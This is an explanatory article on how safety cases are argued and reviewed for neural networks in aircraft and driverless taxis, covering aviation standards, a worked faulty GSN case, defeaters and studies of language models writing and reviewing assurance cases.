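  - **Goal:** Its requirements are correct, complete and verifiable.
  - **Goal:** The development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples.
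  - **Goal:** Nobody uses the network outside the scope that the stakeholders wanted.
- **Goal:** The component has Correctness.
  - **Goal:** The training process met its requirements.
  - **Goal:** The qualification data, which serve for the final check, represent the foreseeable operating conditions.
  - **Goal:** The trained network meets its requirements on those data.
  - **Goal:** The version on the aircraft's computer does too.
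- **Goal:** The component has Innocuity.
  - **Goal:** The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component.
  - **Goal:** Requirements on the component, or on the systems that use its output, mitigate every one.

The study's sample requirements would not satisfy the premise about completeness. The system requirement is to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway during approach and landing, but it leaves out the distance from the centreline and sets no limit on the error. It also covers the approach, although the images show only an aircraft moving along the runway. A reviewer would have to reject an Intent argument that relied on these requirements, but Paul and colleagues offer them as illustrations, so the gaps do not refute the method.

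The requirement on the training data has a different weakness. The data must include artificial variations covering every known, non-malicious change in the input that can affect the output. Developers can meet this requirement and still get a network that handles those changes badly, so they also need a requirement on the network's error under each change. Paul and colleagues leave the quality of this requirement outside their scope.

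For Correctness, they want the development and qualification data to be logically independent, and neither activity to have access to the other's data. This is stricter than keeping training and test images apart within one team, and car developers could adopt it directly. They also require the same image processing in development, qualification and flight, because a property that engineers verified on the ground might otherwise not hold in flight.

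Innocuity was the hardest to argue. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for code that no requirement needs, but nobody can identify which parts of a network are superfluous. Paul and colleagues instead count any behaviour of the network that could contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, including a wrong output for an ordinary image. If the assessment finds every such condition and the requirements mitigate each one, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

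The reasoning is valid but, like the argument about the kettle, relies on a complete list. Paul and colleagues admit that completeness is hard to prove and that their list is not exhaustive. Their broad definition makes the list easier to complete, because "the network gives a dangerously wrong estimate" covers many cases. It also makes the argument depend mostly on the mitigation.

### Do three networks fail independently?

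A network cannot detect its own errors, so the study relies on the flight management system to detect them. That system must announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. It does not have to announce one when two networks agree on the same wrong answer. The study does not state how long a cycle lasts. If each cycle lasted one second, an aircraft moving at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres before the announcement. In the version without human supervision, the announcement helps only if another system responds to it.

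Agreement between networks is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Separate cameras protect against a dirty lens or a broken cable. But the study describes one network, trained on images from one wing, and does not show that it works with the other two views. Even if engineers trained a separate network for each camera, all three would probably share a design, image processing and kinds of training data, so they could all have the weakness at night.

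Darkness could cause joint failures here, as heavy rain does for the taxi's camera and radar. If each network is dangerously wrong in 1 of 1,000 landings and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together in about 1 of 330,000 landings. If a tenth of landings are at night and all the errors happen then, the figure rises to about 1 in 34,000, even if the errors are otherwise independent.

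Paul and colleagues chose three cameras as a simple example and note that other designs are possible. A stronger design would include a source that does not depend on images, such as satellite positioning.

The study supplies no evidence for the premises, so its argument is a template rather than a finished safety case. Its open questions include how to define an abnormal image, quantify a network's failure probability, test whether data are representative and detect a network's failures in flight. These questions are also central to the taxi's safety case. The main gain from moving to level A was the premise that lets requirements on other systems mitigate the network's errors, which the engineers' earlier arguments for a level D system did not need.

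### The unfinished standard and the regulators' rules

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and the supporting information and use cases not expected until June 2027.

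The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it above level C, which rules out the runway system. The idea for its W-shaped process comes from a project that EASA and Daedalean reported in 2020. One V of the W covers the data, training and checking of the model, and the other covers putting the model into the aircraft's hardware and software.

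EASA has published guidance as concept papers. Like the draft standard, the guidance initially excludes levels A and B and networks that keep learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* lists the guidance's four building blocks as trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* leaves workable ways of meeting parts of the guidance to further research. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation in September 2026.

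The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the approaches from the perspective of three aerospace companies.

| | EASA's guidance | ED-324 draft | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled, with records from collection to the final model | Quality criteria, and rules for collecting, preparing and dividing the data | The data must cover the range of valid inputs |
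| Requirements | Performance targets, plus a numerical bound on how well the network handles new inputs | Requirements on the learned part, checked against the trained model and again after installation | Requirements on measurable characteristics, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes |
| Explanation | Technical explanations for developers and assessors, usable ones for pilots and controllers | No separate process among those that Bezzecchi and colleagues list | People must be able to understand or oversee the system's decisions |

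EASA allows for networks that nobody can fully explain, but expects extra safety measures for them. The FAA objects that the ED-324 draft concentrates on how developers work instead of on the finished network. The objection is reasonable, because a team can follow a careful process and still produce a network that makes large errors at night. But test results are only as reliable as the test data, so a safety case needs evidence about both the development process and the finished network.

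The FAA has agreed on a method for at least one real network, a small one built by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report, still calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

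### What changes when the argument moves to a car

Failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal, so aviation's scale would probably put the taxi's detector at level A or B. Carmakers therefore cannot adopt a finished method from aviation for this network. They can reuse parts of aviation's argument, but each part relies on conditions that may not hold on the road.

A runway is a simpler environment than a street. It has standard markings and few unexpected objects, and the network has to estimate only two numbers, for which a simulator can provide the exact values. On a street, the detector has to recognise people in any clothing and posture, even when they are partly hidden. This weakens the premises that the requirements are complete and that the qualification data represent the operating conditions. Aviation has only a partial advantage, because Paul and colleagues expect the operating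 conditions for most practical networks to be unbounded. Road engineers have had to confront this problem more directly, and ISO 21448 explicitly requires an argument about unknown hazardous scenarios.

When a network recommends a poor cruising altitude, a trained pilot has time to reject it. The taxi has no driver, and at 50 km/h its distance from the pedestrian shrinks from 40 to 25 metres in about one second. A car developer who copies the Innocuity argument therefore loses one of its easiest mitigations and must replace the pilot with automatic braking or a second sensor, supported by its own evidence. At Level 2 a driver is present, but the developer must show that an ordinary, possibly distracted driver will react in time.

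**Approval before use.** An aircraft maker has to persuade a regulator before the aircraft flies. This matters even more for the Overarching Properties than for a checklist, because the regulator must also judge whether the objectives are the right ones. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a vehicle may reach the road without an outsider having challenged the premises of its safety argument. This weakens the confidence argument. As written, though, the new UN rules for automated driving go further than DO-178C, because they require an explicit safety case and an assessment of it.

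**Fleet size.** The taxi's illustrative limit is one collision in 100 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet that drives 3.2 million kilometres a week, the distance NHTSA reported for Waymo's system, would have one collision about every 31 weeks. A fleet a hundred times as large would have about three a week with the same network. The argument from "meets its failure rate" to "acceptable risk" therefore needs a limit on total harm as well as on harm per kilometre. High mileage also gives road developers a better chance of measuring rare failures in real use.

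Paul and colleagues describe their approach as mainly for assuring systems at design time. EASA requires an impact analysis whenever developers change the platform on which an approved network runs. Carmakers can send new software to a whole fleet within days, so the premise that the installed network is the one the engineers verified may no longer hold. Road practice is ahead of aviation in using operational data to reopen claims, but Waymo's school-bus incidents show that developers need to check updates as quickly as they release them.

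An aircraft software team receives its safety requirements from a separate process, whereas a company that develops a driverless car may write the requirements, train the network and judge the results itself. Pedestrians whom the car could hit are also stakeholders, but they have no part in this work. The car's safety case therefore needs to argue for the assumption that stakeholders know how to express what they want, which aircraft developers may state without justification. The argument should show who looked for missing requirements and whether those people were independent of the team that built the network.

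According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the aviation committee behind ED-324 drew on the road standard UL 4600 and on York's AMLAS method.

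## Reviewing the finished safety case

A regulator or independent assessor who receives the taxi's safety case usually knows less about the taxi than its developers, who may leave out facts that seem obvious to them. The case may also be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic control case, which can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may comment on its presentation instead of its reasoning.

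The GSN standard divides a review into four stages. Reviewers first find the claims, the evidence and the links between them. They then look for structural errors, such as circular arguments and claims without support, and after that they check that the wording is clear and complete. Only in the last stage do they ask whether the argument is convincing. Software can help with the structure, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that existing tools offer limited help with content and evidence. A reviewer can work through the last stage in five steps:

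1. Read the claims alone.
2. Check that each step has a warrant.
3. Compare each item of evidence with the exact claim it supports.
4. Challenge the assumptions.
5. Look for what is missing.

### A faulty case for the pedestrian detector

The following invented case would pass a check of its structure. Every goal has support, and no claim supports itself.

- **Goal G1:** The pedestrian detector is sufficiently reliable.
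  - **Context C1:** Definition of the operational design domain.
  - **Context C2:** Version 2.1 of the network.
  - **Assumption A1:** The radar detects every pedestrian whom the network misses.
  - **Strategy S1:** Argument over the phases of development.
    - **Goal G2:** The team prepared the data correctly.
      - **Solution Sn1:** Label audit and coverage report.
    - **Goal G3:** The team trained the network correctly.
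      - **Solution Sn2:** Training log.
    - **Goal G4:** The network detects pedestrians in time for the taxi to stop.
      - **Solution Sn3:** Report on 3,000 test encounters with version 2.0, without a failure.
    - **Goal G5:** The runtime monitor warns when the network misses a pedestrian.
      - **Solution Sn4:** Report that the monitor flagged 95 percent of unfamiliar test images.

Reading the claims without the evidence makes vague claims easier to notice, because a long test report can make them look solid. G1 has no threshold, so no test result could contradict it. Somebody might consider a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten "sufficiently reliable". G4 is almost as vague, because it could mean every pedestrian or most of them. The developers should replace G4's wording with the taxi's requirement of timely detection in 999 of 1,000 encounters.

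To check a warrant, the reviewer tries to imagine a situation in which all the lower claims are true and the upper one is false. This is easy here because no lower claim limits false alarms, so G2 to G5 could all be true of a network that reported a pedestrian in every image. Each phase can therefore go well without the detector being safe. The nn-dependability-kit diagram has the same weakness.

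For the third step, *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023) suggests looking for hidden premises by imagining a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts the evidence but rejects the claim, and asking what this person might believe. The paper points out that evidence is always evidence of a particular claim. For example, a rock on the floor behind a broken window suggests that a rock broke the window, but only if the rock was not already lying there.

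An opponent of G4 could accept all 3,000 successful encounters and still believe that version 2.1 behaves differently from version 2.0. The only sign of this fault is that the version numbers in C2 and Sn3 don't match, which a reviewer can easily overlook because the test report is sound. An opponent of G5 could point out that networks also miss ordinary pedestrians in familiar images. Sn4 doesn't address these misses because it is evidence only that the monitor recognises unfamiliar images.

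This method reveals the premises that people actually dispute, which the developers can then support. McCardel and colleagues do not expect it to turn the argument into a proof, because a premise strong enough to guarantee the conclusion would usually be an overstatement.

An assumption deserves as much scrutiny as any other claim. Rushby finds little difference between the two, since a conclusion needs all its support to be true. A reviewer can therefore rewrite each assumption as a goal and look for evidence that supports it. A1 has none. If the radar caught every pedestrian whom the network missed, as A1 assumes, the taxi could drive safely with the network switched off. A1 leaves out the main risk, which is that the radar and the network both miss the same person.

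The diagram doesn't show evidence that was left out, so the reviewer has to look outside it, for example by asking for a list of every test the team ran on version 2.1, whether or not the case cites it. Suppose the list includes a trial in which the network missed 4 of 60 people in dark coats on wet nights. If such encounters make up 2 percent of the taxi's total, they alone would cause a failure in about 1 of every 750 encounters, which is more than the requirement allows for all conditions together. Sixty encounters are a small sample and the true rate may be lower, but the developers cannot leave the trial out of the case.

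### Confidence in the test results

If the developers repeat the 3,000 encounters with version 2.1 and again find no failures, the reviewer still has to decide how far to trust the result. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) marks six points in a GSN pattern where a learned component needs a confidence argument. Two concern the surrounding system: whether the assumptions about the operational design domain and the interfaces are valid, and whether the requirements are sufficient for the system's safety. The others concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results.

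They express the purpose of a test as an inference:

test score on a sample > target ⇒ P(the network meets its guarantee, given that the assumptions hold) > required probability

Burton and colleagues derive four claims that support the step from the left side, which developers can measure, to the right side, which matters on the road. The doubts in the table are examples for the taxi.

| Claim in the confidence argument | Possible doubt |
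|---|---|
| The sample can reveal faults that would break the requirement | It contains too few people in dark coats |
| The sample represents the conditions of use | The team recorded it in one district in summer |
| The score is related to the required performance | A score for separate images hides long runs of misses |
| The result extends to the whole domain, even if some causes of failure are unknown | Nobody tested a kind of scooter that has since become common |

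The researchers then looked for evidence against the first claim. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a public set of street scenes, and studied its feature maps. Each map shows where in an image the network responds to a particular pattern. They selected ten maps that were active mainly for the lower half of a person's body. In 383 images from Munich, each of these maps was active for 80 to 85 percent of pedestrians. When the researchers masked the lower half of each detected person, the figures fell to between 5 and 25 percent.

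Burton and colleagues treat this as counterevidence, because a network can score well overall on a test set even if it relies too much on legs. The experiment is weaker than it looks, because they chose the maps for their response to the lower body, which made a large drop likely, and they do not report how many masked pedestrians the network then failed to detect. The result is a good reason to test detection of people behind prams and parked cars separately, but it does not show that the detector misses them.

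They also apply the four claims to proofs of stability under small image changes, and find it unclear how such proofs relate to the required performance on the road. They conclude that existing ways of evaluating such networks have limited value as safety evidence, and that combining methods may be more convincing.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

A team can leave out an unfavourable trial without meaning to deceive anyone. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. This confirmation bias is a standard objection to safety cases, and Rushby considers it one of the two main problems in evaluating them. The other is how to judge the effect of known doubts on the whole argument.

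The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because escaped fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, severely criticised the safety case in his 2009 report.

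Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ did not properly check the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

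The review is strong evidence that a safety case and an independent adviser can both fail. Counting the open hazards would have given a reviewer grounds to reject the case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. A new name does little to prevent bias, because authors can fill in a risk case as mechanically as a safety case.

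### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A stronger defence is to make authors record defeaters of their own argument. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes defeaters as doubts or objections that reflect gaps in evidence and reasoning. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires developers to search for defeaters, record them and answer them with new evidence, a change to the system or an explicit decision to accept the remaining risk.

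GSN has an extension for the same purpose. It distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are counterarguments with their own support, from undercutting defeaters, which are further facts that weaken an argument. With a corrected claim, the faulty case could include one of each:

- **Goal G4:** In at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, version 2.1 detects the pedestrian in time.
  - **Solution Sn3:** Report on 3,000 test encounters without a failure.
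  - **Defeater D1**, against the link from Sn3 to G4: The tests used version 2.0.
  - **Defeater D2**, against G4: Version 2.1 missed 4 of 60 people in dark coats on wet nights.

D1 is undercutting because it removes a reason to believe G4 without showing that G4 is false. A new test of version 2.1 would answer D1. D2 is rebutting because it is a reason to think G4 is false. A good average over another 3,000 encounters would not answer D2, since the average could again hide the results for the same group of pedestrians. The developers have to retrain the network or restrict the domain, and then test wet nights separately.

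Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. Developers can never be sure they have reached it, because nobody can list every possible objection, or "defeater". Developers may also choose defeaters that are easy to answer. The method therefore works best if people outside the team contribute defeaters.

### Assurance 2.0 in a self-driving car

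In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end driving system. They replace their top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a "side claim" that these requirements are complete and correct. The side claim makes the warrant for this step explicit, while many steps in DO-178C's implicit argument have no stated warrant.

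Chen and colleagues then divide the case into three phases (requirements, testing and operation) and these phases into 15 stages in total. For each stage they consider the people, tools, methods, materials and environment, and how well the developers have checked each one. This produces at least 150 smaller cases before anyone adds a defeater. They created 15 spreadsheets to keep track of these cases, and they are planning software that will turn the spreadsheets into diagrams.

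The published part covers the materials for requirements, the people in testing and the methods used in operation. Its evidence consists mainly of documents, résumés and audit reports. For example, the test manager's résumé supports a claim that the staff are suitable, and a report on the manager's qualifications supports the résumé. Qualified staff are necessary, but they can still run a test with too few people in dark coats. The published tables have no column for defeaters, which are the method's main protection against bias.

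One row also contains an error that a reviewer would find by reading the claims alone. The claim for the stage in which engineers run the tests is about the staff who set up the test environment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence. Their work gives developers a thorough list of topics for a safety case, but the published part does not show that AV2.0 is safe.

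### Can reviewers put a number on their confidence?

A single figure, such as 97 percent confidence that G1 is true, would be convenient for a regulator. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one from the confidence in each claim and item of evidence. In a 2017 paper, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, five used other formal methods for combining evidence, and two used something else. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the inventors had used to illustrate their methods, and found that all twelve methods could produce implausible figures.

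For example, suppose G1 depends on ten claims, and a reviewer is 99 percent confident in nine of them but knows that the tenth is false. The average is 89 percent, even though the argument for G1 fails. Multiplying the ten figures gives the correct answer, zero, but multiplication can mislead in other cases. If the reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the ten claims, the product is 60 percent. That figure is right only if the ten doubts are independent. If they all come from one suspicious data set, the true figure could be as high as 95 percent.

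Rushby is more optimistic about probabilistic methods than the NASA report his work grew out of. This disagreement matters less for individual test results. For example, the claim that 3,000 failure-free encounters give 95 percent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 follows from counted trials and stated assumptions. But it applies only to G4, and a reviewer should not accept it as a figure for the whole case.

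### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin, since the fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha may have had other causes. In a 2017 study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill collected evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases from more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. This method can show what experienced people believe and why, but it cannot measure how many accidents the cases prevented.

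Support for GSN diagrams rests mostly on experience and plausibility. Yu and colleagues repeat the common view that diagrams avoid the ambiguous wording and tangled cross-references of prose. This is reasonable, but it does not show that reviewers find more faults in a diagram than in prose. Chen and colleagues cite MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson's criticism that GSN shows an argument's structure but offers little guidance on whether its evidence is good enough. They add that engineers sometimes draw the diagram only to document decisions they have already made.

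Researchers could test directly, and at low cost, whether GSN helps reviewers find faults. They could plant the same faults in a GSN diagram and a prose version of a safety case, randomly assign reviewers to one or the other, and count the faults each group finds. Measuring GSN's effect on accidents would be much harder because accidents are rare.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that the direct evidence for prescriptive standards is also weak. For neural networks in cars, there is no long-established list of precautions to follow, so developers have to explain why their evidence is enough. A written argument at least gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

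### Language models as authors

Safety cases take months to write, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) put 19 questions about GSN to GPT-4. It answered most of them well but got the shapes used for assumptions and justifications wrong. They then had it write 32 safety cases, 16 for an X-ray machine and 16 for a car component that assesses the road surface from tyre noise. Both systems already had published safety cases to compare against.

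| Measure | X-ray machine | Tyre noise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the published case (1 best, 5 worst) | 3.38 | 3.0 |
| Reasonableness of the content (1 best, 5 worst) | 2.31 | 2.69 |
| Automatic score for similar meaning (1 is the maximum) | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Three people gave the first two ratings. The high automatic scores suggest that a generated case can be worded much like a good one even when human readers consider its argument mediocre. In one X-ray case, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with safety standards and cited "compliance certification documents" as evidence. The researchers counted this as a valid addition, but they had given GPT-4 no information about the machine in that run. A reviewer would have to find out whether the documents exist. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) added a lane management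 system to the experiments and again found moderate accuracy.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveys 14 works on language models and safety cases for NASA. Only eight described a study of how well the models performed. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had written and missed or only partly matched the rest. The survey gives no rate of false objections, which a reviewer would also need to know.

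Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had yet shown that language models were effective for this work. The test cases were small academic examples that were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have reproduced them from memory. They also doubt that automation will save much money, because thinking through a safety case is harder than typing it. Researchers do not know how well people supervise a model, which is a different task from writing an argument.

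In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) suggests that people may sometimes produce good cases because they struggle. A team that accepts a fluent AI-written draft may never have the discussion in which somebody remembers the dark coats. But he also expects that engineers may one day have to justify not using AI.

### Language models as reviewers

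Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of four published safety cases, including one for Baidu's Apollo prediction software. The reviews followed the GSN standard's four stages, and the researchers tried three kinds of instructions. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of stage and instructions, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the average ratings for the last and hardest stage, criticising the argument, when the models received detailed steps and an example review.

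| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The four models' objections were clearly explained but only moderately useful. In the safety case for a drug infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the goal "overinfusion is mitigated" as unsupported. Gemini flagged a second goal with the same label, even though that one had support. All four models missed some undeveloped goals and sometimes reported problems that did not exist. They also criticised references to documents that the researchers could not give them.

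The models often disagreed about how good a case was. Yu and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Nine of the twelve values were negative, and the highest was 0.15. A developer could therefore get a favourable review by trying several models and submitting the best result.

These ratings do not measure what share of faults the models missed or how many of their objections were wrong. Yu and colleagues could not calculate either figure because they had no public set of safety cases with a complete list of known faults. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Testing them alongside human reviewers on cases with planted faults would provide both figures.

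*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses cases generated by GPT-4o. The original data contained only the text of the elements, and GPT-4o added the links between them afterwards. This suggests that reviewers of generated cases should be especially suspicious of links a model added later, because each link needs a warrant.

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) notes more generally that most existing methods rely on what the model learned in training instead of the product's own documents, so their arguments can be correct in form but unsound in content. Giving a model access to the test reports should help, but the reviewer still has to open each report and compare its version number with the one in the claim.
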